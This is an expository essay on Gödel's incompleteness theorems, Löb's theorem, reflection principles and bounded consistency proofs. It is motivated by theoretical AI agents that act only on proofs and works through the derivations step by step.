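# Why a formal system cannot verify its own proofs, and what follows for agents that act only on proven optimality

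## Formal systems, proofs and soundness

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, specified so exactly that a computer can check whether a piece of reasoning follows them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such systems. The first is that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some questions of arithmetic undecided. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency. So no such system can prove that everything it proves is true. This limit matters for a small family of theoretical programs in artificial intelligence research that choose an action or rewrite their own code only after finding a proof that the choice meets a stated standard. How much it affects them depends on exactly what it rules out, which is less than short summaries usually suggest.

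### Axioms, rules and proofs

Robinson arithmetic, or Q for short, is about the weakest system that counts as arithmetic for this purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists its seven axioms. The language of Q has the sign 0 for zero and a stroke ′ for "the next number after", so 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2. Three axioms govern the stroke: zero comes after no number, different numbers have different successors, and every number except zero is a successor. Two more define multiplication. The remaining two define addition:

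- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′

In words, adding zero changes nothing, and to add the successor of y one adds y and then takes one more step. Now suppose the rules of inference allow anyone to put particular numbers for the letters in an axiom, and to replace one side of a proven equation by the other. Three lines then prove that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ (the second addition axiom, with 0′ for x and 0 for y)
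2. 0′ + 0 = 0′ (the first addition axiom, with 0′ for x)
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0′′ (line 1, with the right side of line 2 put in place of its left side)

A proof is a finite list of this kind, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford define a proof in a simple logical system as a list in which each line is an axiom, a hypothesis, or follows from earlier lines by the system's one rule, modus ponens. This rule lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Systems with so few rules need more lines to reach 1 + 1 = 2, but their proofs work the same way.

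Checking the list takes no understanding of numbers. A program compares line 1 with the axiom symbol by symbol, does the same for line 2, carries out the replacement and compares the result with line 3. If the third line were 0′ + 0′ = 0′, the comparison would fail at the end of the string. A formal system must by definition have an algorithm that recognises its axioms and another that recognises a legitimate step. There can be infinitely many axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard system of arithmetic, adds to Q the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. PA has one such axiom for every property its language can express, and a program can still recognise an induction axiom by its form.

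Finding proofs is much harder than checking them. A program can check all strings in order of length and eventually find a proof of any theorem. But if a sentence has no proof, the search never ends, and for a consistent system that contains Q, no algorithm can determine for every sentence whether it has a proof.

T stands for a formal system strong enough for elementary arithmetic, and φ stands for any sentence in its language. "T proves φ" means that some correct list of lines ends in φ.

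### How numbers can stand for proofs

The sentences of T are about numbers, whereas proofs are strings of symbols, so Gödel used a code to turn strings into numbers. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, each symbol has a number: 1 for 0, 2 for the stroke, 3 for +, 4 for ×, 5 for =, and so on. To code a string, one takes the prime numbers in order, raises each to the number of the corresponding symbol, and multiplies the results. The string "0 = 0" gives the sequence 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so the string can be recovered from its code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and hence the string 0′. The codes grow quickly (line 2 of the proof above has the code 9,529,830,560,250), but nobody needs to write them out. A whole proof can be coded as a single number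 in the same way, with the codes of its lines as the exponents.

Under this code, facts about strings become facts about numbers. Sider's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a handout for philosophy students, gives the easy example that a string has exactly four symbols if and only if its code is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and by no other prime. "Is a proof of" also becomes a relation between two numbers, but defining it takes far more work. It is the forty-fifth in Gödel's chain of definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007).

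The language of T therefore contains a formula, Prf(n, φ), that is true exactly when n is the code of a proof of φ in T. (Strictly, the formula mentions the code of φ, not φ itself.) Because checking a proof is mechanical, T proves Prf(n, φ) whenever n codes a proof of φ, and proves its negation whenever n does not.

"φ is provable in T" is then the arithmetical sentence "there is a number n such that Prf(n, φ)", which logicians write as □φ. Whenever T proves φ, it also proves □φ, because the code of the actual proof is such an n. But when φ has no proof, T may be unable to prove that no number codes a proof of φ, even though it can rule out each number individually.

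### Consistency, soundness and completeness

T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so T is consistent exactly when it does not prove some chosen absurdity, such as 0 = 0′. If ⊥ stands for that absurdity, the arithmetical sentence "not □⊥", or Con(T), expresses the consistency of T.

T is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. And T is sound if everything it proves is true. (Both words have a second use, for systems of pure logic, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* takes care to separate: there "sound" means that only logically valid sentences have proofs, and "complete" that all of them do.)

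Consistency and completeness depend only on which strings have proofs, while soundness also depends on what the sentences mean, because the theorems must be true of the numbers they are about. A sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. A consistent system can still be unsound, and the standard example comes from Gödel's theorems.

In its modern form, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that if a consistent formal system T contains Q, or Q can be translated into T, then the language of T has a sentence such that T proves neither it nor its negation. Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency. He assumed ω-consistency, which means that T never proves "some number has property P" while also proving, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number lacks P. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.

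The other conditions are also needed. Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is also complete and contains everything in Q, but it is not a formal system because no algorithm can recognise any set of axioms for it.

Gödel's proof constructs a sentence G for which T proves the equivalence "G if and only if not □G". Suppose T proved G. It would then prove □G, as it does for all its theorems, and by the equivalence it would also prove "not □G", which is a contradiction. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove it. The common description of G as "true but unprovable" means unprovable in T. A system that adds G to T as an axiom proves G in one line, but has an undecided sentence of its own.

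Let T be a consistent formal system with at least a little more arithmetic than Q (PA has more than enough). By the second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T). The reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough to carry out inside T, which gives a proof in T of "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

The theorem also requires Con(T) to use the ordinary definition of provability. Rosser devised an artificial definition, under which a proof counts only if no proof of the negation has a smaller code. For a consistent system, the two definitions pick out the same theorems. T can prove its own "consistency" when it is stated using Rosser's definition, but this does not give T a proof of Con(T).

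The loss is easy to overstate. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* observes that an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so a proof of Con(T) within T would give no reason to believe that T is consistent. The theorem also leaves open proofs of consistency by other means. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936, using a form of induction that PA lacks.

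A system can be consistent but unsound. One example is PA with the added axiom "not Con(PA)", which states that PA is inconsistent. If adding this axiom led to a contradiction, PA would prove the axiom's negation, Con(PA). Assuming, as nearly everyone does, that PA is consistent, it has no such proof, so the enlarged system is also consistent. But the new axiom is false, because it states that some number codes a proof of ⊥ in PA, and no number does.

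A program that checks the proofs of PA one after another, stopping only if it finds a contradiction, will run forever. The enlarged system proves that it will stop. This falsehood never leads to a contradiction within the system, which proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA but also proves, for each particular number, that that number does not. So even a guarantee that a system is consistent would not guarantee that everything it proves is true.

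### What "verifying a proof" can mean

Whether a formal system can verify its own proofs depends on which of three different activities we mean by "verify".

Sometimes verifying a proof means checking that a given string follows the rules. A short program can do this, and for each string T can prove whether it is a proof of φ.

At other times it means accepting the conclusion of a proof one holds, as when someone checks the three lines above and concludes that 1 + 1 = 2. T can do this too, because any sentence φ with a proof in T is by definition a theorem of T. T can even prove, for any particular number n and sentence φ, that "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ and therefore the whole conditional. If n does not, then T proves that it does not, and the conditional follows because its first half is false.

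What remains is accepting in advance the conclusions of all proofs, those nobody has yet seen included. In symbols this is □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for every sentence φ. It looks like a small step from the conditionals of the last paragraph, but those concerned one definite number each, and □φ says only that there is some number or other. Put the absurdity ⊥ for φ. The conditional "if ⊥ is provable, then ⊥" is just another way of writing "⊥ is not provable", which is Con(T), and the second incompleteness theorem applies. A consistent T therefore cannot prove □φ → φ across the board. (A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is more exact: T proves □φ → φ only for those φ that it proves anyway.)

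Only this advance acceptance is out of reach, and only for T's own resources. A person who thinks that T's axioms are true, and that its rules never lead from truth to falsehood, can argue that all its theorems are true, because the first line of any proof is true and so is each line after it. This argument uses the notion of truth for sentences of T, and by a theorem usually credited to Alfred Tarski, no formula in T's language defines that notion. The person is therefore reasoning in a richer system, whose soundness is open to the same question.

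A program that acts only on proofs can do most of its work without proving that T is sound. Suppose it drops its current plan whenever it finds a proof in T that another plan would earn more. It generates strings, checks each one, and acts when one passes. Its designers still need T to be sound. If T were the enlarged version of PA, the program might find a flawless proof that the search for a contradiction ends, stake everything on that result, and wait forever. Gödel's limit applies to the program itself when it has to judge a policy of relying on T, such as a successor program that will do whatever T proves best, or its own conduct next year. It cannot check the proofs that will guide those choices one at a time, because they do not exist yet.

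## Why a system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true

Anyone who relies on proofs that nobody has found yet needs the general principle that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Logicians call this a reflection principle. T's language can express it, at least one sentence φ at a time, and Löb's theorem determines exactly which cases T can prove.

### Three forms of the principle

For one sentence φ, the reflection principle is the conditional □φ → φ.

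The claim that T is sound for all sentences is a list of conditionals of the form "if T proves φ, then φ", one for every sentence φ in T's language. Logicians call this list local reflection. By Tarski's theorem, T's language cannot express the single sentence "every theorem of T is true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why a statement of T's soundness in T's own language has to be an infinite scheme.

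The third form, uniform reflection, allows free variables. Let φ(x) be a formula with a place x for a number, such as "x is even". Uniform reflection is the scheme "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". It is strictly stronger than local reflection, according to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023). It adds the step from "T proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on" to "φ holds of every number".

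Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a case where T proves that it can prove every instance of a general statement, but does not prove the general statement itself. Take any number g. If g does not code a proof of ⊥, a finite computation shows this, and T can reproduce the computation. If g does code a proof of ⊥, then T is inconsistent and proves everything. Either way, T proves "g does not code a proof of ⊥". PA and stronger systems can carry out this reasoning, so T proves "for every g, T proves that g does not code a proof of ⊥". Uniform reflection would let T conclude "for every g, g does not code a proof of ⊥", which is Con(T).

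Local reflection contains Con(T) more directly, as its case for ⊥. Any other sentence that T refutes gives the same result. For example, T refutes 1 + 1 = 3, so within T the conditional "if T proves 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3" is equivalent to "T does not prove 1 + 1 = 3", which is equivalent to Con(T).

### The derivability conditions

Löb's theorem depends on three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. (The arrow → stands for "if … then", and ↔ for "if and only if".)

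- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Whatever has a proof in T provably has one.
- D2: T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). If a conditional and its first half both have proofs, so does its second half.
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ. If φ has a proof, then T also has a proof that φ has a proof.

*A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi, 2019) traces the first two conditions to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and the third to Löb. The chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains why PA meets all three. D1 holds because the actual proof of φ can be checked in T. For D2, a proof of φ → χ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of χ when χ is added as a last line by modus ponens. PA can define this operation on codes and prove that it always works. D3 takes much more work, about a dozen pages, because it amounts to carrying out the argument for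 D1 inside PA.

D1 is a rule about sentences that T has already proved, though it is easy to misread as φ → □φ, which would mean that T proves every truth. The Gödel sentence G is true but has no proof, so φ → □φ is false when φ is G. D3 does have this form, with □φ in place of φ. This case is different because □φ states that a number with a certain property exists, and a finite computation can confirm that a given number has the property. For every sentence of this kind, PA proves that if the sentence is true, it has a proof.

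### Löb's theorem, line by line

Gödel's G is equivalent, in T, to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent, in T, to its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. Löb showed in 1955 that T does prove H, although at first it also seems possible that H is unprovable and false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited the general theorem behind this answer to the anonymous referee of his paper, who was Henkin.

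The theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. H is a special case because T proves □H → H, which is one half of the equivalence.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". By the diagonal lemma, for any formula A(x) of T's language there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(the code of D). Gödel's G comes from taking A(x) to be "x codes a sentence with no proof". To get ψ, we take A(x) to be "if x codes a provable sentence, then φ". If T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves each of the following lines.

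1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). This is what the diagonal lemma gives.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). T has just proved line 2, so by D1 it proves that line 2 has a proof.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). By D2, if ψ has a proof as well, then so does the conclusion that line 2 draws from ψ.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). This is D2 again, applied to the right-hand side of line 4.
6. □ψ → □□ψ. This is D3 for the sentence ψ.
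7. □ψ → □φ. Line 5 needed □ψ and □□ψ, and by line 6 the first brings the second with it. So a proof of ψ would guarantee a proof of φ.
8. □φ → φ. This is the assumption of the theorem, and no other line assumes anything about φ.
9. □ψ → φ. Lines 7 and 8 form a chain.
10. ψ. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
11. □ψ. T has now proved ψ, so D1 applies.
12. φ. This follows from lines 9 and 11 by modus ponens.

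*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares Löb's proof to Curry's paradox, which seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Take a sentence S that amounts to "if S is true, there is a Santa Claus". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and so does the first half of that conditional, so there is a Santa Claus. We have now shown that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. That is exactly what S states, so S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". The step from "S is true" to what S states needs no assumption, but the step from "φ is provable" to φ does, and the proof uses that assumption in line 8.

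The converse of the theorem is trivial. If T proves φ, it proves every conditional with φ as its consequent, including □φ → φ. So T proves the reflection principle for exactly the sentences that are its theorems. The principle adds nothing in those cases, because T already proves φ.

### An example: Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Let R be the sentence "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". Someone who trusts PA will accept R even if they have no opinion about the conjecture. R seems to be about the reliability of PA rather than about number theory.

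Suppose that PA proved R. Let ψ be a sentence that is equivalent in PA to "if PA proves ψ, then Goldbach's conjecture is true", where Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By lines 1 to 7, PA proves that if it proves ψ, it also proves the conjecture. By R, PA proves that if it proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. Together these give "if PA proves ψ, then Goldbach's conjecture is true", which is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. PA then also proves that it proves ψ, and from this and the quoted sentence it proves Goldbach's conjecture.

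A program could carry out this conversion, taking a proof of R as input and producing a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. A mathematician who proved R in PA would therefore already have a proof of the conjecture, so proving R cannot be a modest first step that leaves the conjecture for later. The theorem provides no shortcut to the conjecture either, since the conversion requires a proof of R.

PA could prove R if it could assume its own consistency. If the conjecture is false, then some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and PA can prove this by a finite check. If PA also proved the conjecture, it would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves "if Con(PA), then R". The same argument works for any statement that every number has some checkable property. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* gives a more general version, in which Con(T)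 is equivalent to reflection restricted to universal statements whose individual cases are quick to compute. For sentences of other forms, consistency may not be enough. For example, the system PA plus "not Con(PA)" is consistent but unsound.

### The second incompleteness theorem as a special case

Replacing φ with ⊥ in the twelve lines makes ψ equivalent to □ψ → ⊥, which is "not □ψ", so ψ is Gödel's sentence G. Line 7 becomes □G → □⊥, or "if G has a proof, T is inconsistent". Lines 1 to 7 are therefore Gödel's argument about G, carried out inside T. Line 8 becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(T), and line 12 becomes ⊥. So if T proves Con(T), it also proves a contradiction, which means that a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

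Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with "not φ" added as an axiom. T′ proves "not φ" and therefore "not □φ", the statement that T has no proof of φ. T has no proof of φ exactly when T′ is consistent, so T′ has proved its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, T′ is inconsistent. This means that "not φ" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

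Some readers find this second route easier to believe because it does not use the sentence ψ. It still depends on self-reference, which is used to prove the second incompleteness theorem.

### A system with its own soundness as an axiom

T cannot prove the reflection principle, but we can try adding it to T in two ways, only one of which gives a consistent system.

The first is to take T and add, for every φ, the axiom □φ → φ, where □ still means provability in T. Call the result T′. If T is sound, the new axioms are true, so T′ is sound too. For each φ, T′ proves that if T proves φ, then φ. But proofs in T′ may use the new axioms, and □ does not cover such proofs. T′ cannot prove its own soundness, just as T could not prove its own. Adding reflection axioms for T′ produces a third system with the same limitation, and so on.

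The second attempt to close the gap uses a system with axioms about itself. The self-reference that produced ψ makes this possible, because one can write the program that recognises the axioms so that it refers to the system it defines. This system, T\*, contains the axioms of T and, for every φ, the axiom □\*φ → φ, where □\* means provability in T\*, including the new axioms. In effect, T\* has an axiom that all its own theorems are true.

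T\* is inconsistent. Line 8 of Löb's proof is now an axiom for every φ, so T\* proves every φ. A shorter derivation uses the fact that T\* can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □\*(□\*φ → φ) → □\*φ:

1. □\*⊥ → ⊥. This is an axiom of T\*.
2. □\*(□\*⊥ → ⊥). An axiom has a one-line proof, so D1 applies.
3. □\*(□\*⊥ → ⊥) → □\*⊥. This is Löb's theorem for ⊥, proved in T\*.
4. □\*⊥. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
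5. ⊥. This follows from lines 1 and 4.

This argument uses only one of the new axioms, so dropping the others would not help. A system whose only additional axiom is "this system is consistent" is still inconsistent.

The same derivation fails for T′ at line 2, which would have to be □(□⊥ → ⊥). This formula means that T proves □⊥ → ⊥, which is an axiom of T′ but not a theorem of T.

The contradiction does not mean that the original system, T, had proofs of contradictions all along. The forum post *AI reflection problem* discusses this question when it considers the same repair for an artificial reasoner. The five lines are a proof in T\* because the first line is an axiom there. That line has no justification in T, and T has exactly the proofs it had before.

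A truth predicate does not avoid this problem. If T's language had a formula True(x) for which T proved True(φ) ↔ φ for every φ, the formula would satisfy D1, D2, D3 and the reflection principle, so by Löb's argument T would prove every sentence. *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives a version of Tarski's theorem in this way. One can consistently add a new truth predicate that applies only to the old sentences, but Weaver notes that it then covers only reasoning in the old system. He concludes that no consistent extension of a system lets one infer φ, in general, from the provability of φ in that extension.

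Replacing the axioms □φ → φ with a rule that lets T infer φ once it has proved □φ would be harmless but of little use. If T is sound, any □φ it proves is true, so φ already has a proof and the rule adds no theorems. Löb's theorem rules out proving the conditional □φ → φ for sentences T does not prove, and a principle about future proofs consists mostly of such conditionals.

### What a proof of soundness in T would be worth

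Even if someone proved □φ → φ in T for every φ, the proof would be no better evidence of T's soundness than a proof of Con(T) in T, because an inconsistent T proves these conditionals too. A person would already have to trust proofs in T to take it as evidence.

By Löb's theorem, a proof of □⊥ → ⊥ in T can be turned into a proof of ⊥. Only an inconsistent system has such a proof, so anyone who found one should stop using T. A consistent system can also prove something false about itself. For example, PA plus "not Con(PA)" is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. It also refutes □⊥ → ⊥, an instance of its own reflection principle, because it proves both □⊥ and "not ⊥".

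A consistency proof from a weaker and less doubtful system would have reassured people. In the 1920s, Hilbert hoped to prove, by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that the strong theories of mathematics never lead to contradiction. The second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof for any theory that can already do the elementary reasoning. If set theory cannot prove its own consistency, then a weaker theory, whose theorems set theory also proves, cannot prove set theory's consistency either. A stronger system can prove that T is consistent, but somebody who doubts T has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger system. This does not settle whether there are good grounds other than proofs for trusting T.

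### Which premises the argument needs

The twelve lines use D1, D2, D3, the diagonal lemma and a little logic. The logic is hard to dispute, since no line uses the law of excluded middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the incompleteness theorems also hold for systems with intuitionistic logic, which lacks that law.

D1 holds for any formula that represents provability in T. If a formula fails D1, T has a theorem but cannot prove that the formula holds of it. The formula "x has a proof in Robinson arithmetic" fails D1 when T is PA. It satisfies D2 and D3, and PA proves that Robinson arithmetic is consistent. But Robinson arithmetic is weaker than PA, so this does not give PA a proof of Con(PA).

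Giving up D2 or D3 has stranger effects. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019), also by Kurahashi, describes an example of each.

- Andrzej Mostowski's definition drops D2. A proof counts only if it is not a proof of 0 ≠ 0. That 0 ≠ 0 has no proof that counts is then true by definition, and PA proves it at once. D1 and D3 survive. D2 fails because two proofs that count might combine into one that ends in 0 ≠ 0, and T cannot rule this out.
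- Solomon Feferman's definition drops D3. It changes the description of T's axioms so that, roughly, an axiom counts only if it and the axioms before it do not lead to a contradiction. PA proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms that count. D1 and D2 survive. D3 fails because no finite computation can confirm that an axiom counts: one would have to exclude infinitely many possible proofs of a contradiction.

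Rosser's definition is a third example. Under it, a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of the sentence's negation has a smaller code. Some versions satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3, but none satisfies both, because T would then be inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

If T is consistent, each of these definitions picks out exactly the theorems of T. But T cannot prove that any of them agrees with the ordinary definition of provability, because that would turn its easy consistency proof into a proof of Con(T). Dropping a condition therefore lets T prove a consistency sentence, but we can show that this sentence is equivalent to T's consistency only by assuming that T is consistent.

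In 1973, Robert Jeroslow did without D2 by strengthening D3 to cover every arithmetical term that denotes a sentence. From D1 and this stronger condition, he showed that T does not prove "no sentence is provable together with its negation". *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) also describes replacing D2 with a stronger D3. D1 and D2 alone are not enough for this consistency statement, because Kurahashi lists a provability predicate that satisfies both and for which T proves the statement. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, therefore cannot be right about this statement in taking Jeroslow to have shown that D1 and D2 suffice without D3. Jeroslow's result lets us drop D2 only for consistency. Löb's theorem still needs all three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

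D3 follows from D1 and D2 if those two hold in their stronger versions, with free variables, and the predicate has the usual form "there is a proof". The ordinary definition of provability satisfies these stronger versions. Kurahashi credits the result to Wilfried Buchholz.

The exact definition of "consistent" also matters when the predicate is unusual. Kurahashi compares three versions: no formula is provable together with its negation, 0 ≠ 0 is not provable, and some formula is not provable. Each implies the next, but the reverse implications can fail for artificial predicates. D1, D2 and D3 together guarantee that T cannot prove the second version, but they do not guarantee that T cannot prove the third, which Gödel used in 1931.

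The derivability conditions need more arithmetic than the diagonal lemma, which already works in Robinson arithmetic. Grobner puts the safe level at a system called IΣ₁, which is Robinson arithmetic plus induction for statements of the form "there is a number with this checkable property". With the usual codings, a weaker system is enough. It has induction only for properties that a bounded search can decide, plus an axiom that powers such as 2ⁿ always exist. In Robinson arithmetic itself, the conditions can fail, especially D3, and the standard proof does not work. A. Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved a version of the second theorem for Robinson arithmetic in 1976, but logicians still disagree about whether a sentence in such a weak system expresses consistency at all. Some specially weakened theories do prove their own consistency.

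## How much of its own soundness a system can verify

By Löb's theorem, T proves the reflection principle only for its own theorems. T can still prove a good deal about its own proofs, as long as each statement concerns one proof, one finite set of axioms, or proofs up to one fixed length. But T cannot always combine infinitely many of these statements into one.

### One proof at a time

T can check any particular proof, and for any particular string t it proves "if t is a proof of φ, then φ", whether or not t is one. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this the explicit reflection principle. He traces it to a suggestion Gödel made in 1938, and he and a co-author proved it independently in 1992.

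Explicit reflection does not require trusting T as a whole, because anyone who has the proof t can check it. The ordinary principle □φ → φ does not specify a proof to check.

### Each number, but not all numbers

If T is consistent, then for each number n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but T does not prove Con(T), the general statement that no number codes such a proof.

It is often unsurprising that a system can prove each instance of a statement but not the general statement. Weaver's example is the statement that the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred 9s. This might be true for every n without any general reason, which would leave nothing to base a general proof on. Consistency seems a better candidate for a general proof, because T can prove in advance that every instance has a proof. By Weaver's argument, T proves "for each n, T can prove that n does not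 code a proof of 0 = 1", but it still cannot conclude that no n codes such a proof.

The result is of little use for telling a consistent system from an inconsistent one, because the argument also covers the case where some n codes a proof of 0 = 1 and T therefore proves everything. If T were inconsistent, the statement "for each n, T can prove that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" would still be true, and T would still prove it. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, calls the property this statement describes a very weak notion of consistency.

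Heck also compares it with the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. If the conjecture is true, PA proves every case, since each case is a finite check. But the conjecture's truth does not guarantee that PA proves that PA proves every case. Weaver's argument includes a case where T is inconsistent, which has no counterpart here because a counterexample to the conjecture would not make PA inconsistent.

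### Finite fragments of Peano arithmetic

PA has infinitely many axioms, but each proof uses only finitely many of them. Let PAₖ be the system with only the first k axioms, in some fixed order. For each k, PA proves Con(PAₖ). Logicians call this property reflexivity, and Andrzej Mostowski proved that PA has it.

The natural argument for PA's consistency is that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so they never lead to 0 = 1. This argument cannot be carried out in PA because, by Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. But for each n, there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for sentences up to complexity level n, where complexity is roughly the number of switches between "for all" and "there is". PA proves Trₙ(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ up to that level. Since PAₖ has only finitely many axioms, some level covers them all.

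One difficulty is that a proof from simple axioms may pass through much more complicated formulas. Gerhard Gentzen's cut elimination theorem gives a method for rewriting any proof so that its formulas are no more complicated than the axioms and the conclusion. The rewritten proof can be enormous, and no fixed number of repeated exponentials bounds the increase in size, according to Pudlák (1998) in *The Lengths of Proofs*. But PA can prove that the rewriting always ends. It can then show, line by line, that everything in a rewritten proof from PAₖ is true according to Trₙ, whereas 0 = 1 is not.

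PA cannot prove its own consistency, although the following argument seems to show that it can. Any proof of 0 = 1 in PA would be a proof in some PAₖ. PA proves that PAₖ is consistent, so there is no proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

Someone who trusts PA can accept this argument, but it cannot be carried out in PA. The second step relies on infinitely many proofs, one for each k, and the truth formulas in them grow in complexity without limit. A single proof in PA is finite, so it can use only finitely many of these formulas. PA does prove "for every k, PA proves Con(PAₖ)", but deriving "for every k, PAₖ is consistent" from this requires the uniform reflection principle, the assumption that what PA proves is true.

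Reflexivity also explains why PA needs infinitely many axioms. Suppose finitely many theorems of PA implied all the others. Those theorems would form a system that proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem that system would be inconsistent.

### How long a consistency proof has to be

We can also limit the length of the proofs rather than the axioms. Let Con(T, n) be the sentence "no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If T is consistent, it can prove Con(T, n) for each n by checking every string of at most n symbols. This is infeasible in practice, since an alphabet of ten symbols gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 symbols. The question is whether T has a shorter proof.

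Harvey Friedman raised it in 1979. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, sets out what he and Friedman established:

- Suppose T is consistent, contains a certain weak system of arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognise in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input). Then there is some ε > 0 such that every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols. This is Friedman's lower bound.
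- If T also has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences of the objects it is about, it has proofs of Con(T, n) whose length is at most polynomial in n. Pudlák proved this upper bound. It also holds for PA and for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, whose infinitely many axioms follow a few fixed patterns.
- Some proof systems have a rule for introducing a name c for an object once one has proved that an object of that kind exists. With this rule, the lower bound rises to a constant times n/(log n)². For theories of the kind just described with finitely many axioms, the upper bound falls to a constant times n.

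The lower bound comes from a bounded version of Gödel's sentence, which amounts to "I have no proof in T of length at most n". This sentence is true, and any proof of it must have more than n symbols. T can derive it from the bounded consistency statement in a short proof, so a very short proof of the consistency statement would give a proof of the Gödel sentence with at most n symbols, which is impossible. The upper bound uses the partial truth formulas again. A proof with n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity, so T needs a truth formula only up to that level. Pudlák showed that the argument can stay short.

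The number n takes only about log n digits to write, so Con(T, n) is a short sentence. The lower bound is exponential in that sentence's length, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out. Gödel's second theorem follows from this bound. If T proved Con(T), substituting any number n into that general statement would give a proof of Con(T, n) with about log n symbols, which for large n is fewer than the lower bound of n^ε.

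The polynomial proofs establish bounded consistency with far less work than a search through all strings. But they are proofs in T, so they won't reassure anyone who doubts T. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes an imaginary sceptic called Ulphia who accepts only some weaker system S. If S had a manageable proof that PA has no contradiction short enough for people ever to write down, she would have reason to stop looking for a contradiction. Pudlák and others conjecture that in such weak systems the proofs grow faster than any polynomial. If so, any proof Ulphia could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

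A related conjecture is that if T proves Con(S), then S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n). Proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem about the difficulty of computation, so a proof is unlikely to come soon. The conjecture would be false if it required only that T be stronger than S. Pavel Hrubeš found a way to extend S with a true sentence that S cannot prove, such that S itself still has polynomial-length proofs of the extended system's bounded consistency.

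Bounded consistency, Con(T, n), only excludes contradictions, so a short proof can still have a false conclusion. For example, the system PA plus "not Con(PA)" proves the false statement "not Con(PA)" in one line, because that statement is an axiom. Bounded consistency is therefore not enough even for a program that never looks at longer proofs, such as AIXItl, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter.

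### Systems with an axiom of their own consistency

Adding the axiom "this system is consistent" to a system with the usual arithmetic makes the system inconsistent. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001), the logician Dan Willard describes several systems weak enough to remain consistent when this axiom is added.

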